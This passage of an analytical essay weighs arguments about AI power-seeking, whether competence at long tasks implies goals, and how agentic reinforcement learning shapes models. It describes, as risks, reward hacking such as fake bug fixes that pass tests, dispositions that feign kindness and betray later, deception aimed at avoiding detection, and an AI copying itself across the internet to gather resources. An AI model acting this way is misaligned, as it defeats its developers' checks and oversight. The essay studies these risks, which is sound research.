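Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the link between goals and power without relying on the theorem alone. One objection is that moderate power is usually enough, but they answer that this depends on the goal. An agent that wants to have fun tonight has little use for vast resources, while one that wants to maximize pleasure, with no limit in time or space, could always use more. They think developers have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. They also argue that an agent with a more direct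 way to reach its goal may still seek power, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may matter more to survival. Finally, they argue that an AI running on a jumble of learned habits instead of one consistent goal would probably still be able to plan, and that a planner would notice that power is useful.

They claim only that the argument from instrumental convergence is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. This is compatible with Thorstad's verdict on the leading arguments, and on both positions $R$ is far from certain.

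If Thorstad's doubts justify cutting $R$ to, say, 0.02, the total risk falls to about 1 percent even without either critique of current methods. Cutting $A$ from 0.8 to 0.2 then removes a further 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points when $R$ was 0.099. The agency-level claim therefore matters most to people who think an AI system's goals are likely to be dangerous.

### When both claims are true

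Accepting both claims may seem doubly reassuring. If $C$ and $A$ are both 0.2, the product is $0.2\times0.2\times0.099$, or 0.4 percent.

But that calculation uses the wrong value for $A$, which has to describe the systems that reach the dangerous level. Anyone who accepts the capability-level claim believes that current methods will not produce those systems, so the tool-like character of current methods is little evidence about them. If the methods that replace current ones are as likely to produce goal-directed systems as Carlsmith's figure suggests, $A$ goes back to 0.8 and the risk is 1.6 percent, four times as high.

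More generally, let $s$ be the chance that capable systems, if they come, come from current methods. Then

$$A=s\,A_{\text{current}}+(1-s)\,A_{\text{later}}$$

With $A_{\text{current}}$ at 0.2 and $A_{\text{later}}$ at 0.8, the risk given capable systems is 2 percent if $s$ is 1, about 5 percent if $s$ is one half, and 7.9 percent if $s$ is 0. Every argument that current methods will fall short lowers $s$, which makes the agency-level claim less reassuring. The capability-level claim still implies more time before capable systems arrive, but how much that time helps depends on how people use it.

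Byrnes, for example, holds both views and is more worried as a result. It annoys him that people so often infer from the limits of LLMs that fears of an AI catastrophe are foolish. He writes that he would feel slightly less concerned if he thought LLMs were sufficient, because he expects the AI that replaces them to rely more on RL and therefore be less safe.

One of Byrnes's readers asked why unknown algorithms should be harder to control, since they might have favourable properties of their own. The question is reasonable, and $A_{\text{later}}$ is a guess about something nobody has built. Byrnes replied that he was comparing LLMs with brain-like AI, or at least with systems that learn largely from reward, rather than with a complete mystery. The systems that LeCun wants to build would also have objectives by design, so LeCun's optimism about them depends on their having the right objectives,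 not on the agency-level claim.

The choice between the claims also affects policy. In the 2023 discussion, Byrnes judged that a pause in training ever-larger models would probably be good if dangerous AI turns out to be a scaled-up LLM. He thought a pause would probably be counterproductive if dangerous AI needs a different kind of algorithm, because he expected more effort to go into finding that algorithm. Others in the discussion thought a pause could slow that search too, since LLMs help researchers write code and share ideas.

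The reassuring case therefore depends on the capability-level claim being false. Current methods would have to produce systems that can do the most important work while remaining tools, and those systems would have to be good enough that few people wanted anything else. Carlsmith writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if planning, strategically aware systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

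He doubts that this will happen, because much of what people want done, from running a company to winning a war, requires planning. Even parts without goals could be combined to do that planning. He imagines replacing a chief executive with several systems, one to propose plans, one to predict their effect on earnings, one to predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and one to divide them into tasks. Together they would be trying to raise the company's earnings, even though no single system would be.

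## Whether competence at long tasks can come without goals

Anyone who finds the agency-level claim reassuring has to believe that an AI could run a company or a research programme for months and still be a tool. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares writes that imagining an AI that succeeds at long tasks without wanting more means imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

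In 2023, some people pointed out that LLMs did not seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted dangerous agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the LLMs of the time were also bad at long tasks, and that these two facts were more or less the same.

### Soares's argument step by step

1. Long tasks take place in a world that nobody can fully observe and that keeps producing surprises.
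2. A system that reliably finishes such tasks has to notice each setback, find a way past it and return to the same target.
3. Returning to the same target whatever happens is wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense.
4. What the system wants need not be what its developers trained it to do or what its users asked for.

Arithmetic supports step 2. Suppose a job has 50 stages, with a 5 percent chance of a setback at each. A system that cannot recover from any setback finishes the job $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent, of the time. A system that repairs nine setbacks out of ten finishes it $0.995^{50}$, or about 78 percent, of the time. With only two stages, the same systems would succeed about 90 and 99 percent of the time, so the ability to recover matters much more in long tasks than in short ones. Recovery also has to lead back to the original target, because a system that took up a new project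 after each setback would not finish the original one.

Step 3 is true by definition, and Soares admits that his point seems almost tautological. He treats wanting as a matter of degree, so a chess program that wins no matter how its opponent plays already has a little of it, because it is steering the board toward checkmate.

Most of the danger comes from step 4, which Soares says he supports with even less argument than the rest. His evidence is the gap between what evolution selected people for and what they want. But early humans had no idea what evolution was selecting for, whereas a developer can describe a task in words to a model that understands them. Understanding a goal does not guarantee wanting it, but the comparison with evolution may exaggerate the size of the mismatch.

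### Who chooses the target

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training on human preferences, replied under the essay that Soares had overstated the link. If a system is good at working out which action would produce the most of X, Christiano would test whether it wants X by asking it the same question about Y. If it switches without difficulty, it is skilled at predicting consequences and has no attachment to X. For example, an LLM that drafts a tenant's case and the landlord's equally well has no attachment to either side.

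Christiano accepts that one can define wanting so that an LLM with tools wants whatever its prompt asks for. But people can then change what the AI wants by changing the prompt, and arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. He calls it a sleight of hand to argue first that a system that completes a long task must have wanted to complete it, and then that a system that wants something will undermine the people testing it, because "want" means different things in the two claims.

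One of Soares's defenders answered that being able to do something without wanting a particular outcome does not show that one can do it without wanting anything. A person can think up a plan to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but they are still trying to answer a question, probably because answering it serves some other goal. Similarly, a human lawyer who would argue for either the tenant or the landlord usually wants to win, or at least to get paid.

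The reply works for people because we know they have other goals. It is weaker for LLMs, because whether they have other goals is the point in dispute. Another reader compared an LLM with a calculator, whose output depends only on its input. One could say a calculator aims at correct sums, but it would be useless to describe it as caring about anything else, even if it is part of a larger system that does.

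Other readers sympathetic to Soares said that LLMs with suitable prompts and scaffolds already want things to some degree. They thought the definition of wanting should not depend on whether people can see and control those wants. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the essay's conclusion much weaker. Steps 1 to 3 then show only that a working system steers toward something, which might be exactly what the user typed. Any conclusion beyond that depends on step 4.

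Christiano also expects more powerful AI to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that gets high reward across a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with it. This tendency would grow with competence in general and have no special connection to long tasks.

Suppose two systems are equally good at week-long jobs, one because of imitation and a good scaffold, and the other because of RL in thousands of environments. Soares's argument implies that they want things to about the same degree, whereas Christiano's implies that the second is much more worrying. A reader who shared Christiano's doubts said that those doubts would no longer be reassuring if most of an agent's power came from RL.

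### Asking for the whole plan or the next step

A tool that only answers questions might seem able to handle a long task by writing out the whole plan in advance. Soares had argued elsewhere that such plans are usually too big to write. If a research project consists of 20 experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan has to cover

$$3^{20}\approx 3.5\ \text{billion}$$

sequences of results. For each of them, the planner would have to work out how a scientist's ideas should change in response to results that will mostly never occur. Even chess is too complicated for a program to list, before the game starts, what to do against every possible line of play.

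A question-answerer can usefully handle a long task in two ways. It can recommend running another planner as events unfold, or it can ask for each new observation and return the next move, which people may not understand. Soares thinks both leave people with the same control problem they would have with an agent, and that calling the system an "oracle" only makes them feel better about it.

Sceptics replied that asking a system 20 times instead of once doesn't change the system. It might have no goal beyond giving a good answer each time, even if the answers add up to a long project.

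Whether this is true may depend on how developers train the answerer. One reader imagined an AI working on a six-month objective while a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how much it seems to help. The AI would have reason to care about the reviewer's opinion of the current hour, but little reason to care about the state of the world six months later. If developers instead gave a single reward at the end, the AI would learn to produce the final result by whatever means worked.

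Training on hourly ratings penalizes good moves that the reviewer doesn't understand. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this drawback would be. Judging whole six-month projects has a drawback too, since each project yields only one result to learn from, so hourly ratings might be competitive. In a review attached to Soares's essay, Byrnes considers this sort of approach sound in principle but doubts that it is practical.

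### Designs, novels and other tasks without surprises

Soares's first step assumes that obstacles keep arising during a long task, which is not true of some long tasks. One reader distinguished planning from design. Founding a company requires responding to events, whereas an AI might design a rocket in one pass, the way an LLM answers a question. Human engineers would build the prototype, discover what they had forgotten to specify, and come back with a better specification, so the AI would never have to deal with an obstacle.

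The same reader reported the opposing view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that nobody designs a rocket in one pass. Engineers try an idea, see it fail in their heads or on a test stand, and try another. This process has the same structure as overcoming setbacks in the world. The reasoning models that developers now build with RL fit this description better than the LLMs of 2023 did, since they work through a problem at length before answering. But a model that abandons a faulty proof and starts another is overcoming mathematical obstacles, and its goal can end when it gives the answer. A design task may therefore require narrow goal-directedness without giving the system a reason to care about anything outside the design.

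A commenter, almost certainly Alex Turner, complained that the essay made no falsifiable predictions and offered two of his own. They were about novels because Soares had used a book series with lots of foreshadowing as an example of a long task. The commenter was 70 percent confident that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half the time against a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who did not know which was which, or LLMs that agreed with human judges at least 70 percent of the time on similar tasks. If that happened, he was 85 percent confident that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together these imply a probability of $0.70\times0.85$, or about 60 percent, that a tool would write a competitive novel by the deadline.

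Nobody seems to have held this contest, and the evidence from around the deadline suggests that the AI would have lost. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), published two months before the deadline, compared human and AI writing in blind tests, but the passages were no longer than 450 words. It describes whole books as feasible with human steering and repeated prompting. *WebNovelBench* (2025) is closer to the contest, since it ranks machine-written stories against 4,000 novels by people, but these are web novels and an LLM does the judging. *CreAgentive* (2025) describes a system of cooperating AI agents and claims that the system's fiction is comparable to *Worm*, a human-written web novel, but beating one chosen book is much easier than beating a random one.

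Later work also suggests that length remained a problem. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) reports that human readers gave ten LLM-written books, averaging 49,000 words, more than 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency. But the LLMs worked from outlines, the readers rated no human books for comparison, and the study notes that raters have trouble following books of this length consistently. Wan and Chen's *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (September 2026) still described full-length novels as a challenge and noted that most existing methods stopped at about 10,000 words. They report that their own system's stories did not noticeably decline in quality between 10,000 and 100,000 words.

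AI does better at short fiction than at novels. According to *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* in The Indian Express, American readers found three ChatGPT stories better and more absorbing than three stories from established literary journals. So AI's weakness in novels was probably more in holding a long story together than in writing good sentences.

The 85 percent forecast is harder to judge because nobody agreed on how to measure whether a system is tool-like. One reply called this measurement problem almost the whole disagreement. Turner suggested polling AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things, which would at least have settled a bet.

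Even a clear result would have been weak evidence for or against Soares's argument. Christiano pointed out that an author can foreshadow by deciding what will happen, writing it down and then planting hints. Wan and Chen's system also keeps track of the state of its story, and a scaffold can do this kind of record-keeping. A novelist doesn't have to overcome the kind of obstacles that a competitor or a broken machine creates. So an AI could write a fine novel without the skill that Soares considers dangerous, which makes his own example a poor one.

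Christiano asked for a better example of something an AI could not do until it wanted things. A defender cited a test that Soares had proposed in another discussion. Developers would train a model only on text from 1990 or earlier, ask it what a superintelligent machine should do, and see whether it proposed the indirect answers that researchers later invented, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. This would be a good test of original thought, but it doesn't measure persistence or performance on long tasks, so it's unclear why passing it would require wants.

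### The older debate about tools and agents

People were arguing about tool-like AI long before LLMs. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the organization that Soares now leads for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but does not drive the car. He suggested that a far more capable AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some end, explaining its reasoning and leaving the decision to the user.

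The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve every action slows the system down, so companies that remove the person would win wherever speed matters. Second, a system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop would learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it. If he is right, tools will be less intelligent as well as slower.

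In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed an alternative, a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task. Someone who wanted a bridge could get designs from several services, have others look for faults in them, and choose one. Drexler expected services to automate AI research too, so that AI could improve rapidly without anyone building a single agent to manage everything.

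Drexler and Gwern were both partly right. Companies now sell AI as a service for separate tasks, much as Drexler described, but they are spending heavily to improve the services that are agents. In his review, Byrnes explains the source of the economic pressure that Gwern described. Someone worried about AI risk may be relieved that LLMs do not try hard to accomplish long-term goals, while an investor may notice the same thing and pay people to fix it. Byrnes says that both are responding to the same trait, and that you can't get its benefit without its drawback. He applies the same reasoning to reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, because the ability to find unexpected loopholes is also the ability to find unexpected solutions.

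Byrnes nevertheless voted against including Soares's essay in a collection of the best posts of 2023, because he thought it meandered and ignored the real counterarguments. One way out he lists is to keep humans in the loop rather than build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. This is essentially Karnofsky's proposal, and Byrnes notes that economic pressure works against it.

### An AI that only explains

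Yoshua Bengio has the most developed modern proposal for competence without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. The 2025 paper that he wrote with Michael Cohen and others describes it as a design, not a finished system. One part proposes theories that might explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\text{data})=\sum_{\text{theories}}P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\text{theory})$$

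Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. One theory of the illness has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90 percent chance that the drug will work. A rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20 percent chance. The overall chance is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2$, or 69 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the drug to work or on what the doctor will do with the answer.

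An ordinary LLM may pick up writers' aims by learning to continue their text. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would then try to infer why. It would treat a lie the same way, as a fact about the world to be explained.

The main objection is that people want things done, and they can easily act on good answers. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that a user can turn a question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it questions and acting on its answers, for example by asking which email is most likely to win a contract. More accurate answers would make that agent more effective, so the design needs restrictions on its use.

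Gwern's point about learning is a further difficulty. In science, a system that can only analyse the data it receives may learn more slowly than one that can choose which experiment to run next. The designers answer that the system could estimate how informative each possible experiment would be and leave scientists to run them. But on a hard problem, the system must also decide which of countless theories to spend computing time on. That decision requires some kind of steering, though only toward better estimates.

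The proposal is more convincing as a safeguard than as a replacement for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Companies could keep using agents, but the agents would be slower and more cautious.

### What the capability critics want to build

LeCun and Richard Sutton think that current methods are inadequate, and both propose to replace them with systems that have goals by design. LeCun's planner would use a world model to predict the state $s_t$ that follows each possible action $a_t$. A cost function $C$ would then score how undesirable each predicted state is, and the planner would look for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

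$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)\qquad\text{where}\qquad s_t=\text{Pred}(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Unlike Bengio's, this formula includes a measure of which states of the world are better. LeCun considers this a safety advantage because developers could write guardrails into the cost function, and the system could do nothing except minimize it. For example, a kitchen robot's cost function might assign a high cost to any predicted state in which its knife comes near a person.

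The difficulty is choosing the costs. In his 2022 paper on the design, LeCun suggests various built-in drives, including one that would reward the system for perceiving joy in nearby humans. Byrnes, who has written a separate critique of the design, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that planners turn harmless-sounding objectives into dangerous ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, which the planner could do by forcibly drugging the human. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

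Sutton, a founder of modern RL and a Turing Award winner, goes further than LeCun. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs have no substantive goal, because predicting the next word does not change anything in the world. Without a goal, he said, there is no right or wrong thing to do, so a system has no basis for learning from its actions.

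Sutton treats the agency-level claim as a reason to believe the capability-level claim. If goals are part of intelligence, a system without them cannot be intelligent, however much it knows. But a definition cannot establish what a system without goals will be able to do. The imaginary machine that answers every question correctly would not be intelligent in Sutton's sense, but it would still transform medicine and engineering. His argument about learning is stronger because it predicts a specific weakness in systems with no stake in results, which is that they will not improve from their own experience.

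In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, propose agents that would learn continuously from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and users could adjust which measurements counted. Byrnes has criticized this proposal too. An agent rewarded for its user's step count might encourage the user to walk more, or it might suggest attaching the step counter to a dog.

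If LeCun or Sutton succeeds, the result will be a more capable system that pursues goals. Their criticism of LLMs therefore supports Soares's view that competence in an unpredictable world comes with steering toward outcomes, and gives no support to the hope that highly capable AI will be a tool. It leaves open whether people can choose the outcomes well.

### Byrnes's either-or argument

Byrnes combines the two critiques into a dilemma. He thinks an AI could do something as hard as inventing a new science only by imitating skilled people or by choosing actions for their expected results, which he calls consequentialism.

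Byrnes argues that if LLMs keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some consequentialist method will produce superintelligence instead. If somebody gives LLMs the full power of consequentialism, they could become superintelligent themselves. In both cases, he expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it. He is still happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design computer chips.

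Byrnes's evidence that ruthlessness is the default comes mostly from RL and planning programs of the 2010s and earlier, which routinely exploited loopholes in their objectives. People are the obvious counterexample, because they choose actions for their results and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to our evolved social instincts, and says nobody yet knows how to build anything equivalent into an AI.

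One reader objected that LLMs might not need anyone to build in concern for others. An LLM that learned to seek outcomes through RL would start from an imitation of people, so its goals might be human-like too. The reader also suggested that training on records of long human projects might teach a model to pursue results the way people do, with concern for others, which would make it a consequentialist but not a ruthless one.

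Byrnes answers with his sealed-box argument that the influence of human data would fade over centuries of unaided invention. This is plausible, but the argument less clearly applies to a system that has done a few years' worth of new research, which could already be enough to transform the economy or threaten people. The values of such a system might be largely imitated from humans, even if its methods were consequentialist.

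Byrnes's two options therefore leave out LLMs that fall between getting their abilities "primarily" from imitation and using the "full powers" of consequentialism. The reader who raised the objection believed that LLMs with RL and better memory could probably make open-ended progress in the box. But he expected developers to make them ruthless by accident, unless they knew exactly what they were doing or were extremely lucky.

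## How reinforcement learning on agent tasks changed training after 2024

Sutton argues that LLMs have no goal because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. In agentic RL, a computer carries out some of the model's output as commands, and the results determine how training adjusts the model. Since 2024, this kind of training has gone from a finishing step to a central part of how developers build their leading systems.

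### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose a calendar program leaves out the last day of every month. A developer can use the bug to train a model as follows.

1. The developer copies the program onto an isolated computer and writes tests that it will pass only if each month has the right number of days. This computer, with its files and tools, is the environment. The prompt asks the model to fix the bug.
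2. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a search for the code that lists the days. The scaffold runs the command and shows the model the output.
3. The model finds a loop that stops one day early and corrects it. When it runs the program, it gets an error, because another part relied on the old loop. It repairs that part too and announces that it has finished. Everything up to the announcement is one attempt.
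4. A checking program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. The model tries the same bug several more times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

A widely used algorithm for step 5 is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced. According to Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, it scores each attempt against the others in its group:

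$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two attempts out of eight pass the tests, the average is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. In simplified form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

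where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\eta$ for the size of the step and $G$ for the number of attempts. $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the words it wrote in attempt $y_i$ at task $x$, and the term beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. A positive score moves them that way, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. GRPO also limits how far one update can go.

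Pretraining uses the same kind of step without the score:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(\text{human text})$$

Pretraining treats every passage that a person wrote as a success, whereas in RL the score depends only on the check. A repair that no programmer would have thought of therefore earns the same reward as a textbook one, and so does a fake repair that leaves the bug in place but makes the program print the right answer for the few months in the tests.

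GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same score. If the model opened an irrelevant file during a successful repair, the update makes it more likely to open that file again. Over thousands of attempts, such accidents should mostly cancel out, leaving the behaviors that successful attempts have in common, such as running the program again after a change.

The algorithm also learns only from differences between attempts in the same group. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that bug. RL can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. This limit changes during training, because a model that has learned to find its way around large programs may start to occasionally fix bugs that it could never fix before.

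### How much RL developers use

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in 2024. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, although OpenAI had not used much more compute to train it. Meanwhile, spending compute on pretraining had become less rewarding. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4 and then quietly retired it.

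Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* remarks on how little compute the early RL stages needed. Leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model, whereas DeepSeek spent about $1 million on RL for R1, by one outside estimate. Few companies publish such figures, and those that exist come from different kinds of sources:

| Model | RL or reasoning stage | Whose figure |
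|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About $1 million | Estimate by Ege Erdil, cited by Epoch AI |
| o3 (2025) | About ten times o1's | Epoch AI's account |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra 253B (2025) | 140,000 GPU-hours, or about $10^{23}$ operations | Nvidia's documentation, as The Decoder reports it |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under $10^{20}$ operations | Microsoft's documentation, as The Decoder reports it |
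| MiMo-V2.6, larger model (2026) | $2.6 million | Xiaomi's own report |

These rows are not fully comparable, because some developers count imitation of worked solutions as reasoning training. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts typical reasoning stages in 2025 at $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ operations. All of Grok 3's training at xAI took more than $10^{26}$, so these stages used between a thousandth and a hundredth as many operations as a very large training run.

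Because RL used such a small share of training compute, developers could increase RL compute tenfold two or three times before it matched the rest of training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that this might take about a year if developers made another jump like the one from o1 to o3 every few months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

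RL also brings less improvement for its compute than longer thinking does. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare the two. He found that giving a model 100 times the compute for each answer improved performance about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in RL. Starting from $10^{23}$ operations, that increase would take $10^{27}$, ten times the total for Grok 3. In the essay's web version, *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord argues that RL has helped mostly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought well, and has improved answers of fixed length by a smaller amount.

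Developers are trying to make the gains from RL more predictable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with RL, and fitted curves that rise and then level off. Their total was nearly three times the GPU-hours Nvidia reported for its model's whole reasoning stage, though the chips may have been different.

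Compute is only part of the cost, because people also have to build the environments and write the checks that score the model's work. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he believes AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized data and RL environments. He gave no source, so the figure is an impression. He inferred from this spending that models are good at coding partly because companies have worked so hard on it, and that people shouldn't assume the models' other abilities are as good.

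### What selection on results favours

Suppose the model gave up at the error message in several of its failed attempts at the calendar bug but carried on in both successful ones. The update then makes it more likely to carry on. If this happens on thousands of other tasks with other obstacles, the model should learn to carry on in general. This persistence is a large part of what Soares means by wanting, and the developer never had to ask for it, because it helps attempts succeed.

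Agentic RL therefore weakens the premise that current systems become competent mainly by imitation. A pretrained model abandons a failing approach because a person would have done so. After agentic RL, it may do so because that led to reward. The two explanations predict different behavior only in situations where people would stop and a successful agent would continue.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* uses three pie charts to describe how this training makes models less safe. He divides a model's behaviour into kindness that lasts when circumstances change, kindness that would turn into betrayal at the first good opportunity, and everything else, such as incoherence and bad temper.

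1. Pretraining produces far more lasting kindness than false kindness, because people who write kindly are rarely plotting anything.
2. Training on human preferences removes most of the incoherence and bad temper. It cannot distinguish lasting from false kindness, because they look the same to the person judging, so the ratio between them stays the same.
3. RL on verifiable rewards selects for success "by any means necessary". The share of false kindness and ruthlessness grows at the expense of the rest.

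Byrnes calls this trade an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but get a worse ratio. His charts are sketches rather than measurements, based partly on general arguments and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones.

A toy calculation shows what would determine the exchange rate. Suppose 95 percent of a model's attempts come from a disposition to do what the user wants and 5 percent from a disposition to pass the check however it can. The well-behaved disposition succeeds 20 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, because it has more routes to choose from. Each round of training keeps the successful attempts and makes the model approach new tasks in the same spirit. The odds in favour of good behaviour after $n$ rounds are

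$$\frac{95}{5}\times\left(\frac{0.20}{0.30}\right)^{n}$$

In this model, the share of any-means attempts is 7 percent after one round, 29 percent after five and 75 percent after ten. If the developer improves the tests until both dispositions succeed equally often, the share stays at 5 percent however long training goes on. If the tests catch enough cheating that any-means attempts succeed less often, the share falls. The effect of training on the share therefore depends entirely on which disposition the tests reward more often.

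Byrnes accepts that developers can improve the rate by repairing faulty environments and using AI to help with supervision, but he doubts that they can eliminate the downside. He argues that whatever an AI is trying to do, it could probably do better by sending out a copy of itself to spread secretly across the internet and gather resources. This part of his argument is weak when applied to current training, because a model on an isolated computer cannot succeed that way, so RL never directly rewards the strategy. The model would have to generalize to it from smaller tricks that did work.

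He was also fairly relaxed about the models of early 2026. In the interview, he described their RL as adding a little consequentialism to imitation, and thought companies had learned to limit the damage since early models such as o3.

### What RL adds to a pretrained model

If RL mostly makes a model better at using what it learned from people, it may weaken the agency-level claim less than its growth suggests. In 2025, three research groups tested whether RL works this way by comparing models before and after RL training.

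Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems, while the RL-trained version has a 60 percent chance on one and no chance on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model has an average success rate of 30 percent, compared with 5 percent for the base model. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

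Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during RL, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

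Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model reasoned soundly in at least one attempt on 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass the tests.

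A base model that needs someone to pick out its one good attempt in 128 would be a poor assistant, but Yue and colleagues say they were measuring potential rather than usefulness. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to extract a good answer without a checker or further training. Their method favours answers to which the base model already gives a high probability. If a model would write one solution 40 percent of the time and two others 30 percent each, raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them changes the shares to about 61, 19 and 19 percent. There are too many possible long answers to list, so the algorithm repeatedly rewrites the answer from a random point onward and usually keeps the version with the higher probability.

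On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a base model with seven billion parameters scored 49.6 percent. Making its choice of each word less random raised this to 69.0. Karan and Du's method reached 74.8, and RL reached 78.5. The method avoids RL training but needs nearly nine times as many tokens per answer. It also beat RL on some tests outside mathematics, but the RL models had been trained only on mathematics problems, and RL had lowered one model's programming score. The result is stronger evidence that base models have hidden ability than that RL adds little.

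Byrnes uses results like these to estimate RL's contribution. If the base model would find the trained model's answer within about 1,000 attempts, RL has supplied roughly ten bits of selection, since $\log_2 1000\approx 10$. He estimates that pretraining supplies hundreds or thousands of bits. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, whereas RL may score a long attempt only once. Xiaomi's figures of three billion tokens and 25,000 attempts per step imply about 120,000 tokens per attempt.

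In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they found an internal signal that would push the base model into the same behaviour. They then had the base model write the text and used the trained model only to determine which signal to add and when.

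Across four pairs of models, this hybrid recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy that RL had added, although the researchers adjusted only 5 to 12 percent of its tokens. It recovered at most 28 percent when they chose the type of signal at random, and only 11 percent for models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones.

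The 76 percent average combines different results for small and large models. On the two harder mathematics tests, the hybrid recovered about 93 percent of the gain for the two smaller pairs, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but about 52 percent for the two larger pairs, with 7 and 32 billion. RL may add more to larger models, or the method may capture its effects on them less well. Either way, applying the 76 percent figure to commercial systems is risky because they are generally larger.

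### Old abilities can still serve a goal

All three studies are about where a model's skills come from. They provide good evidence that RL created few new skills in the models they tested, but much less evidence about whether it made those models goal-directed.

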